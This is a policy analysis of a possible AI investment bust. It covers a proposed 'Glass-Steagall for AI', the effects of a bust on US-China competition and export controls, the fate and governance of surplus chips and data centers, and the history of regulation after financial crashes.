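Ramzanali wants Congress to respond to a crash by barring companies that develop AI models, or software that uses them, from owning data centers, designing chips or running cloud services. These companies could still rent computing power like any other customer. He calls the proposal a Glass-Steagall for AI, after the 1933 law that separated commercial banks from investment banks.

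Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip business. Microsoft would spin off Azure, its cloud division, and Amazon would separate its cloud business from its retail business. Nvidia would sell its stakes in AI developers and would presumably have to give up Hugging Face. OpenAI would leave its data center ventures and sell its shares in AMD and CoreWeave. SpaceX would have to undo its merger with xAI or abandon its plans for data centers in space.

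Ramzanali argues that shared ownership lets the profits of older businesses fund speculation about AI models, which drives up demand for chips and data centers. An independent cloud company would have less reason to subsidize a developer, and the developer would have to convince outside investors that its plans made sense. Ending the subsidies could also help safety, since Jensen and colleagues found that modest subsidies to one developer often make a race more dangerous.

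The effect on safety is still uncertain, because Ramzanali designed the proposal to prevent another crash and increase competition. A data center owner without its own model would have no product to favor, so it might be more willing to refuse a dangerous customer. But it would earn money only by selling computing, and it might be desperate for sales after a crash. Developers would go bankrupt more easily if they lost a rich parent, as xAI would. If the separation made the industry more competitive, there would be more developers of similar strength, which leads to more corner-cutting in race models.

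A breakup could also take too long. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and argued for separating its hardware and software businesses, then dropped the case 13 years later. By then IBM had begun to sell software separately under pressure from the lawsuits, which Ramzanali credits with creating the modern software industry. Congress could act faster by passing a law, but it would have to overcome opposition from the companies that came out of the crash strongest.

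## How an American bust would change the competition with China

A bust would leave many American AI developers poorer, and their best Chinese rivals are only a few months behind. Whether China caught up would depend on how badly the bust hurt Chinese companies, how many chips they could get, and how the American government responded.

### How China could gain

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a short article from a London foreign policy institute, describes one way this could happen:

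1. Investors lose faith in AI because models stop improving quickly and too few users pay for them.
2. American developers run short of money, so they lay off staff and raise prices.
3. They turn away from consumers and toward military and intelligence agencies, which have reliable budgets.
4. Chinese companies sell cheap AI to the countries and industries that can no longer afford American products, as they did with phones, solar panels and electric cars.
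5. These customers come to depend on other Chinese technology too, which makes it expensive to switch back. Chinese AI becomes the standard in much of the world.

Some of these assumptions look weaker than they did in 2025. Models improved rapidly in 2026, although Chatham House had thought they were reaching a plateau. A bust could still begin for another reason, such as high interest rates. Prices might also fall rather than rise. A developer that has been selling below cost may have to charge more, but a bust would leave data centers with spare chips, which their owners would rather rent out cheaply than leave idle.

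The best Chinese models are not always cheaper, either. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI charges $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens for its leading model. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charges twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5. But Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so other companies can offer it for less.

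Open weights also make the last step less certain. A customer can run Kimi on its own servers without sending data to China, and can replace it with another model fairly easily. Replacing a Chinese-built data center or telephone network would be much harder.

Above all, the argument assumes that Chinese companies would still have money to expand while American ones were cutting back.

### How China finances AI

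The Chinese government pays for part of the build-out through subsidies and state investment funds. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China's strategy as narrower investment in manufacturing and consumer products, meant to spread the benefits of AI through the economy without creating a bubble.

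Large technology companies pay for much of the rest. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects China's AI capital expenditure to double to $139 billion in 2026. China's build-out would still be only 15 to 20 percent of the American level.

China's AI developers earn far less than this. Rhodium found that their revenue covers less than 8 percent of the year's spending, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote the study, thinks a shortage of money will probably limit China more than a shortage of chips in the long run. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

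Even the richest Chinese companies now spend more than they take in. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba's business brought in about $3.4 billion in cash, and the company spent $10.1 billion on capital expenditure. Tencent's free cash flow was about −$2.1 billion, though it would have been positive without advance payments for computing. These figures come from InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026), which also lists recent fundraising by Chinese companies: $10.2 billion from an Alibaba share sale, a $29.6 billion loan to ByteDance, and a DeepSeek funding round of at least $11.9 billion.

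Z.AI, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, shows how risky this financing can be. In September 2026 it raised $5 billion, about $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from bonds, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026). The bonds pay no interest, but their owners can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, which is worth doing only if the shares trade above that price. The shares closed at HK$740 on September 17, three-quarters below their June record, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast*. If the price is still below HK$892.50 when the bonds fall due in September 2027, Z.AI will have to repay about $3 billion in cash.

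China may already have built some capacity it cannot use. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was idle. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls the belief that China's data centers are empty a lazy assumption. It tracks more than 1,000 Chinese sites with over 24 gigawatts of total capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Both accounts could be partly right, because a remote data center full of old chips may have no customers while developers elsewhere cannot get enough new chips.

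### Whether a crash would spread to China

A fall in American AI shares would probably soon lower Z.AI's share price, because its shares trade in Hong Kong, where foreign investors can sell freely. If the price were low, Z.AI would have to repay the bonds. DeepSeek and Moonshot might also struggle to raise money if investors everywhere had lost faith in AI.

Alibaba and Tencent are safer because they have large shopping, gaming and advertising businesses inside China. The investment bank Jefferies argued in September that these businesses leave them better protected than American cloud companies, because they can use AI to sell more advertising and goods even if few customers pay for AI directly. But Alphabet and Amazon can do the same. China's state-owned banks are a more distinctive protection, because they can keep lending when private investors would not. Neither would fully protect Chinese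 companies in an economy-wide crash, when Americans would also buy fewer Chinese goods.

The effect on China would also depend on what caused the bust. In January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day after DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivaled American ones. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) warned that such competition raised the risk of an American bubble. If Chinese models caused the bust by taking customers from American developers, China's developers would enter it with growing sales. Trouble at one American company can also help them. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) reports that Zhipu had a rare chance to raise money in June after Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5. A general panic about AI would help Zhipu much less.

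China's largest companies would therefore probably survive a sectoral bust in the United States. The independent developers, which make some of China's best models, would be in more danger.

### How the gap between models might change

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

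Epoch AI, using a different scale, estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. American developers may also have better unreleased models, so China could be further behind the frontier than comparisons of released models show.

The table gives a simple calculation of how a bust might change a three-month gap, measured in months of progress at the speed of the boom. It uses the earlier rough estimates, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that progress slows by about a third if a country's hardware stops growing, and by about two-thirds if its algorithms also improve at half their usual rate.

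| American progress | Chinese progress | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Full speed | 3 months |
| A third slower | Full speed | China 1 month ahead |
| A third slower | A third slower | 3 months |
| A third slower | Half speed | 5 months |
| Two-thirds slower | Half speed | 1 month |

The second row is probably too favorable to China. Chinese developers can study American products and published methods, which makes catching up easier than leading. They would lose some of that help as they caught up, and their progress would slow.

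Some Chinese developers could slow to half speed even without a bust. Many of them trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers until the Commerce Department restricted this in November. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.AI has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent may move as much as half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese chips, which could slow its model development further.

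If these limits stay in place, only a severe American bust could let China overtake the United States. A milder one would give Chinese developers more time to adapt to domestic chips, but they would still need money to buy the chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats economics as more important than ability to the long-term position of open models.

### Tighter or looser export controls

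A Chatham House article suggests that the United States might respond to a bust with new export controls, to keep China from exploiting American weakness. It also notes that smugglers could get around such controls, and that China would have more reason to develop its own chips.

Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council expects pressure in the opposite direction. In *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025), he argues that chipmakers with unsold stock would ask to sell it in China, and that a recession would make the government more eager to trade with the world's second-largest economy. He fears that Washington might even offer Beijing concessions on Taiwan, whose chips would be worth less in a glut. He wants Congress to set a legal minimum for export controls, so that no president could loosen them substantially without its approval.

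The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened export controls during the boom. In January 2026 it began allowing some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip below the company's best. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." In November, during the market fall, the administration tightened the controls on overseas data centers.

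The January rule favors American buyers. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, a seller must show that exports to China will not delay American orders, and may send China at most one chip for every two it has sold for use in the United States.

In a bust, American startups and universities could rent cheap chips immediately, while Chinese buyers would still need export licenses. But one of the licensing rule's main protections is that sellers must show that exports won't disrupt American orders. A seller with many unsold chips could easily show this, so the protection would stop working when Nvidia most wanted to export.

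Allowing more H200 sales might not help China much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Permission to buy Nvidia's best chips would matter far more. Several bills in Congress would make that permission harder to get, including one that would let lawmakers review export licenses (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

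Webster is probably right that a glut would increase the pressure to sell. Whether the government gave in would depend heavily on its relations with Beijing at the time, since it has loosened controls without a bust and tightened them during a market fall.

### Military money in place of private money

The government could also pay American developers to keep working. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the contracts are worth about a thousandth of what the largest technology companies spent on data centers in the first eleven months of 2026. Contracts a hundred times larger would replace only about a tenth of that spending.

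A smaller sum could still keep one or two developers at the frontier, but the armed forces would then influence what those developers built. Anthropic refused some uses of its models in 2026, but a developer with no other source of money could hardly do the same.

Other countries might do the same. According to a Chatham House report (2026), trends including military demand, governments' desire for their own AI and worries about a bubble could bring more competitors into the race and tie it more closely to national security. That would make a later agreement harder to reach, because more governments would have to sign it and military projects are difficult to inspect.

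### Prospects for an agreement

The United States and China have made some limited agreements during the boom. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement caps how powerful the two countries' models can become.

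A bust could make a stronger agreement easier to reach. If both countries' companies had already stopped expanding, the companies would lose less from a limit on large training runs, and each government would have less reason to fear a sudden advance by the other. This is most likely if the bust hurts both countries about equally.

If a bust hurt mainly the United States, China might prefer to catch up before agreeing to a limit. American officials might see a limit as making their losses permanent. Bessent has said that American developers need to keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A smaller lead could also make the race more dangerous in the meantime, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

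### China as a reason to rescue AI companies

Failing companies can also use fear of China to argue for public money, saying that their collapse would let China take the lead and so threaten national security. Trump gave a similar reason for wanting Jensen Huang back at Nvidia. Belshaw's *Think of this as the early stages of a wartime economy* summarizes the writer Nathan Rice's view that AI is effectively a proxy war with China, and that American taxpayers are guaranteeing Silicon Valley's profits as a result.

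The argument has some force if a company's collapse would break up a hard-to-replace research team. But bankruptcy does not destroy chips or trained models, and another American company could hire many of the researchers. The government can also block a sale to a Chinese buyer on national security grounds without paying the shareholders anything.

More spending may not produce much of a lead, either. Chinese developers are only months behind even though China's build-out is less than a fifth the size of America's. Following is cheaper than leading, so the United States could not necessarily spend as little and stay ahead. But the small gap does mean that a company asking for a rescue should have to show how its own survival would affect that gap. If it cannot, the threat from China is a reason to protect American research and computing capacity, but not that company's investors.

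## What would happen to the surplus chips and data centers

When an AI company collapses, its chips and data centers are still there for others to use. Chips and data centers that no longer earn enough to repay what their owners spent on them are called stranded compute. In a bust, universities, startups, foreign buyers and today's largest cloud companies might all be able to get it cheaply. Who ended up with it would affect how easily governments could monitor AI development.

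### From default to new owner

In October 2026 investors began to take seriously the possibility that a neocloud would default. CoreWeave's shares fell 25 percent in a week, and the yearly cost of insuring its debt rose above 10 percent of the amount insured, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) described this as one of the deepest crises of confidence yet in the AI build-out. By mid-November, banks were selling loans tied to data centers and chips, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026).

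A neocloud can fail while its data centers are full, because it often has to refinance its loans before its customers have paid enough to clear them. Feeley (2026) points out in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that life insurers, the main lenders in private data center deals, must hold about nine times as much capital against a bond rated B as against one rated A−. A neocloud whose credit rating falls far enough may therefore lose its largest source of long-term loans just when it needs to refinance.

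Some lenders can take over a borrower's chips. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal that xAI signed in June 2025. If xAI defaults, the lenders can seize Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered their money.

If the borrower files for bankruptcy first, American law stops lenders from seizing anything without the court's permission. The company usually keeps operating while it decides which contracts to keep. It can then renegotiate its debts or ask the court to approve a sale, normally by auction. A lender with a claim on the chips can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, so lenders often end up buying them. Customers who still need the computing power can keep using it during the bankruptcy, so the bankruptcy creates surplus chips only if customers also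 leave.

Bitcoin miners, which also fill warehouses with specialized chips, have already gone through a bust. Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, kept mining, and emerged in January 2024. Five months later it agreed to host CoreWeave's AI chips at sites it had built for mining. Its mining machines could not train AI models, but its power connections were valuable. Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump* reports a smaller bankruptcy. Poolin filed with more than $173 million in liabilities and plans to sell its assets.

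A lender that took over an AI cluster would also need people to run it. McNulty puts the failure rate of AI chips at about 9 percent a year, based on Meta's records of a 54-day training run. At that rate, about 50 chips a day would fail at Colossus. Some faulty chips give wrong answers without crashing and can ruin a long training run before anyone notices. The engineers who know a cluster's weak points might leave before the default, and the lender would then get much less work out of the same chips.

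### Who could buy, and what would limit them

Hyperscalers are the most obvious buyers, because they could use money they had planned to spend on construction. Feeley expects them to compete with sovereign wealth funds and other companies with strong credit ratings, mainly for the sites' electricity. The median American power project completed in 2025 began commercial operation 61 months after requesting a grid connection, while the buyer of a finished site could earn money within months.

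His precedent is Global Crossing, a telecommunications company that said it had spent more than $15 billion on its fiber-optic network. It went bankrupt, and in 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized company for $250 million. At that price, all the shares were worth about $407 million. The shares and the remaining $200 million of debt were together worth about 4 percent of what the company said it had spent on the network.

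AI data centers would probably not lose that much value. Fiber was so plentiful after the dot-com crash that much of it carried no traffic, whereas AI companies were still short of power in 2026. But a severe bust would reduce that shortage, because developers would cancel projects and leave the queue for grid connections. Feeley expects a surplus only of chips, which is more plausible in a mild bust than in a severe one.

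Smaller buyers would face physical obstacles to installing the newest surplus chips. Nvidia's H100, which many developers used to train models in 2023 and 2024, usually comes in an eight-chip server that a university could install in an ordinary machine room. Nvidia's newer rack-scale systems join 72 chips in one liquid-cooled cabinet that weighs more than a ton and draws about 120 kilowatts. Many older server rooms are air-cooled and supply only 10 to 20 kilowatts per cabinet. A university would have to rent such a system in its existing data center or pay for new wiring and plumbing.

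Delays in selling surplus chips would hurt every buyer. Global Crossing's cables carried traffic for years after the sale, but an AI chip stays close to the best available for only two or three years. If chips sat idle for 13 months, as long as Core Scientific spent in bankruptcy, they would lose a large part of those two or three years.

### How fast AI chips lose value

CoreWeave assumes in its accounts that its servers last six years, and in January 2026 its competitor Nebius raised its assumption from four years to five. A longer assumed life spreads the cost over more years, which makes current profits look higher. Critics think six years is too long, and point out that the price of renting an H100 chip at short notice fell by about 57 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025.

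Feeley uses that fall to show how a lender could lose money. Suppose a neocloud borrows $700 million to buy a $1 billion cluster. If the cluster's resale value falls as fast as the rental price, the cluster will be worth only $430 million after two years. But this example leaves out repayments. If the neocloud repays the loan in equal amounts over five years, it will owe $420 million at that point, so selling the cluster would just cover the debt. Lenders would be in much more danger if they had let borrowers delay repayment.

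Feeley's figures also stop when prices were low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for rent at short notice had sold out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 neoclouds rented out H100s for an average of $2.74 an hour, and that the median advertised price was $3.53. These different measures do not form a single trend, but a chip that Nvidia first shipped in 2022 clearly still had plenty of customers.

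Newer chips cost far more to rent than the H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimates that in late November Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the B300 for $10.85. The B200 can do a little over twice as many operations as an H100 at the precision commonly used for training, yet it rented for roughly three and a half times as much. Customers were also paying for its larger memory, which helps run big models.

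Tunguz, an investor, sees a widening price gap between new and old chips as a sign that the old ones are losing value. Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for open-weight models keeps older chips useful. Both could be right, because an old chip can earn more than it did last year even as the price gap widens, as long as customers want more computing than the industry can supply.

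In a glut, an H100's owner would probably keep renting it out, even at a very low price. By Nvidia's figures, an eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour each chip uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour. Cooling, repairs and staff add to that, but an owner who had bought the chip cheaply in a bankruptcy could still make money at 50 cents an hour. The first owner could not, because they had to repay a loan based on a price of $2 or more. A chip that stays useful for six years can therefore still be poor security for a loan.

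An owner short of power might switch off an old chip that still earned money, because a newer chip could earn more from the same electricity. The owner could then sell the old chip to someone with spare power.

### What cheaper compute would buy

An H100 running at about 40 percent of its maximum speed, which is typical of large training runs, performs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours.

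| Price of an H100 | Dollars per hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $119 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $165 million |
| Actual rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $192 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $247 million |
| Price assumed in the earlier estimate | $2.00 | $140 million |
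| Possible price in a glut | $0.50 | $35 million |

At $0.50, many startups and a few universities could afford the final training run. They would still need good data, researchers who know how to design the run, and engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together. They would also have to pay for preliminary experiments and failed runs. A bust might make experienced researchers and engineers easier to hire, because developers would be laying them off.

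A price drop from $2 to $0.50 cuts the cost of training a given model by three quarters. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they would produce the same saving in nine months without a bust. If a bust halved the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, then after about a year and a half training would cost as much as if the boom had continued. A glut would therefore let smaller groups do powerful training runs earlier, but this effect might not last long.

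Cheap chips would affect the use of existing models sooner than the training of new ones. Adapting an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Renting a thousand H100 chips for a month costs about $2 million at $2.74 per chip per hour and $365,000 at $0.50. Someone who wanted to run many AI agents, for good or bad purposes, could do so without training a model.

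### Why regulators want to know who has the chips

Compute governance means using control over chips and data centers to monitor or limit AI development. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms:

- Large AI data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.
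- A chip's owner can stop other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- Regulators can count chips and measure what they do.
- Very few companies can make or design the best ones.

A glut would leave most of this intact. A developer would still need about 29,000 H100s, drawing about 37 megawatts, to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, whatever the chips cost. But a regulator who relies on the few manufacturers that supply the chips learns little about a chip once it has been resold.

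**Training thresholds** count operations rather than dollars, so a fall in prices would not change which models they cover, but more companies could afford to train those models. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and such a run would cost $3.5 million at $0.50 per chip-hour. Regulators who had prepared to supervise a dozen large companies might have to supervise a hundred small ones. California's law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations but requires a published safety plan only from those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup using cheap chips could therefore train a model above the threshold without having to publish a plan.

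**Customer checks** require a cloud company to find out who is renting its chips and to report very large jobs. Sastry and colleagues explain that these checks could show regulators who is using large data centers, since most AI development takes place on rented chips. President Biden's revoked executive order would have required them for foreign customers. Voluntary checks would probably weaken in a glut, because a neocloud close to bankruptcy would be reluctant to turn away a suspicious customer. The checks also wouldn't cover buyers who use their own chips instead of renting from a cloud company.

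**A chip registry** would record every transfer, including sales by resellers, and auditors could use it to trace missing chips. It would be the most useful tool in a glut, but the hardest to set up after the glut had begun, because millions of chips would already be in use with no reliable record of who owned them. Sastry and colleagues warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a registry, and suggest leaving out small consumers.

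**Location checks** could show whether a chip has left the country. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. This works on a secondhand chip as well as a new one, but only if the chip can identify itself securely and its new owner leaves it connected. Lenders would also have reason to want location checks, to know where their collateral is.

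**Export controls** still apply when a chip is resold, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the license requirement by buying from a bankrupt neocloud. But smuggling would become more tempting, because a glut would lower prices in the United States while the controls kept them higher in China. The trade already exists. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of H100s and similar chips. A liquidator who sold thousands of small servers to unknown dealers would make smuggling easier. Rack-scale systems are harder to smuggle because they are heavy and need special cooling.

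### Whether wider access would be good or bad

University researchers would gain a great deal from cheap chips. Sastry and colleagues note that academic and nonprofit projects struggle to outbid rich companies for computing. A $1 million grant pays for about 42 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each, or about 228 at $0.50. With 228, an independent group could test whether a safety method that works on a small model still works on a much bigger one, instead of relying on the developer's account.

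New companies could also compete with those that survived a bust, and people who protect software could use cheap AI to find flaws before attackers do. Sastry and colleagues note that governments could subsidize computing for such defensive work. They add that extra computing helps only people with the skill to use it, and that publicly supported researchers need supervision too, since some could do dangerous work.

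Attackers would benefit from the same low prices. This matters more if a given amount of computing helps attackers more than defenders, which may differ between software and biology. A software company can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly. Cheap computing is therefore more worrying where a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

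Cheap chips would probably bring few new developers into the frontier race. A startup with a $35 million training run would not threaten a leader like Anthropic, which spends billions on computing every quarter. Large companies already near the frontier are the most likely to close the gap, since they could buy a whole cluster from a failed competitor. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead would give the leader more reason to skimp on safety.

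On balance, wider access looks desirable if people rent computing from companies that check their customers. Researchers would still have cheap computing, and after an accident a regulator could find out who had used it. If ownership were scattered and no one kept records, smugglers and attackers would benefit most. Most researchers would gain little, because they would rather not repair their own servers.

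### If the hyperscalers bought everything

Computing power could also become more concentrated. Feeley quotes Elon Musk's prediction of "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. Musk argued that lenders now want borrowers to have income from outside AI data centers. He said his company SpaceX was able to borrow $40 billion for chips because it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

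Ownership of computing power is most likely to become concentrated in a milder bust confined to the AI sector, because hyperscalers would still be profitable and could outbid almost anyone. In an economy-wide crash, they might be too short of cash to buy, and desperate lenders would sell to any remaining buyers.

A regulator could check customers more easily if five companies owned nearly all the large data centers. But these companies also develop AI models or own shares in companies that do, so they could charge rivals more or refuse to serve them. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance, because a rule that relies on a few companies to control access makes those companies more powerful. A government that wanted their help with monitoring might also hesitate to break them up. Ramzanali's proposal for a public cloud, built from stranded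 data centers, would create one large owner outside this group.

Hyperscalers that bought data centers for their power supply might keep the sites, install newer chips, and sell the old ones secondhand. Ownership of data centers would then become more concentrated while older chips spread around the world, and a regulator who monitored only data centers would lose track of those chips.

### Rules to set before a default

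Loan contracts are a good place to start, because they already specify what happens to the chips if the borrower stops paying. A lender could agree to:

- keep a list of the chips' serial numbers and locations;
- sell or lease them only to buyers who accept customer checks and export rules;
- pay the operations team during a takeover;
- let customers erase their models and data before the hardware changes hands.

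The last two terms are in the lender's interest anyway. A working cluster is worth more than an abandoned one, and a developer would rather rent from a neocloud whose failure could not expose the developer's models to strangers. The limit on buyers is harder to negotiate, because it reduces the number of bidders. Lenders would charge more to accept it or leave it out, unless bank and insurance regulators required it of all lenders.

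Private contracts also have limited force in bankruptcy. Courts can approve a sale free of many earlier claims, and judges generally try to get as much money as possible for creditors. Congress would have to change the law to make judges consider security as well. It already requires courts to appoint an ombudsman to advise them when a bankrupt company wants to sell customer records in a way that its privacy policy forbids. A court appointed one in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe. An expert could advise courts on large sales of AI chips in the same way.

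Requiring notice of large sales would be simpler still. Bankruptcy rules normally give creditors at least 21 days' notice of a major sale, but nobody has to tell the officials who enforce export controls. Congress could require sellers to notify the Commerce Department of any sale of more than, say, a thousand advanced chips, including sales by lenders outside bankruptcy, and to give the buyer's name and the chips' destination. Three weeks is probably enough time to investigate a known cloud company but not a newly created one with hidden owners, so the department would also need the power to ask for a delay.

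Foreign purchases already go through a security review, and the sale of Global Crossing shows that this review can work in a crash. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company, withdrew from the original joint bid when American officials raised security concerns. Its Singaporean partner went ahead alone and signed an agreement with American security agencies about who could control the network. The review did not cover American buyers and still would not today. An American dealer could therefore buy a bankrupt company's chips and resell them abroad a few months later. Because of this risk, a record of chips' serial numbers from the first sale onward would be worth having before any large neocloud fails.

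## Whether financial crashes lead to new regulation

Congress would have to pass several of these rules, and it has often regulated finance only after a crash. Some people who want stricter rules for AI companies therefore see a possible bust as an opportunity. Past crashes give them some reason for hope, but most of the laws that followed dealt with fraud, bad lending and misled investors. Laws about dangerous products have usually not come from financial crashes.

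### Why a crash might lead to a law

The political scientist John Kingdon asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why Congress suddenly acts on problems it has ignored for years. He concluded that three things have to come together:

- a problem that politicians feel they must deal with;
- a proposal that specialists have already worked out;
- political conditions that favor action, such as a new government or a change in the public mood.

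A financial crash can open a policy window, a short period in which a law that was politically impossible can pass. The crash can create the problem that a law would address and change the public mood, but it leaves little time to work out a good proposal. The political scientist John Kingdon found that people with a favorite proposal often wait years for a problem to attach it to.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts, fits his theory well. The Senate Banking Committee approved Senator Paul Sarbanes's bill on June 18. A week later WorldCom admitted it had hidden $3.8 billion of expenses. The full Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 in July, and President Bush signed the final version on July 30.

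Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997) covers three hundred years of English and American rules for trading shares and bonds. Over that period, falling prices led to bursts of regulation. Between 1720 and the early 1770s, prices in London went through six long declines, and Parliament considered new restrictions during or soon after five of them. New York passed the first important American securities law in 1792, after a crash that year. Traders took up the telegraph and the telephone almost as soon as they existed, but neither led to a burst of regulation.

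Banner argues that the public is always suspicious of speculators, but restrictions are unpopular while prices rise because too many people are making money. After prices fall, many of the same people want restrictions. He accepts that some crashes led to no new law and that some laws passed without a crash. Most Americans already think AI development is too fast, even though the boom has made many of them richer. If Banner is right, a crash would matter mainly because it would remove the profits that make politicians cautious.

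In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), Romano tests the stronger claim that Congress always responds to a financial crisis with a law that increases regulation. She lists 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010 and three crises: the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of 1984–91, and the crisis of 2007–10. Congress passed ten of the laws during a crisis or within two years of its end. Those periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often during those periods as at other times. The crisis laws also contained more regulation than the others.

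Romano's evidence covers only three crises, and six of the ten laws came from the savings and loan crisis alone. She also accepts that her tests do not prove that crises caused the laws. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, used citations to measure the importance of laws and found that the crisis pattern fits securities laws well but banking laws much less. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) also disputes that crises are the main explanation. By Romano's count, Congress passed 15 of the 25 laws outside a crisis, so people who want AI regulation may not have to wait for one.

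### Whether crisis laws are good and whether they last

Banks are better organized than investors, so they usually get their way. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee 2012) argues that a crisis interrupts this for a while, because ambitious politicians can then win support by organizing the public. Once the public loses interest, the banks recover their influence. Regulators write weaker rules and enforce them less, and eventually Congress cuts back the law passed after the crisis. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

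Laws against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, are especially easy to weaken. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because safer banks lend less, which means fewer jobs. Laws against catastrophic AI risk face a similar problem, because the people they would protect don't know that they would benefit, while the companies that would pay know exactly what the laws cost.

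*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes how the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the 2008 crisis, was weakened. Regulators drafted limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. Congress raised the asset threshold for the closest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. The laws of the 1930s, by contrast, lasted about half a century without much change. Coffee thinks they lasted longer partly because the 1929 crash had more obvious villains, and because after 2008 the banks could promise that looser rules would bring easier credit.

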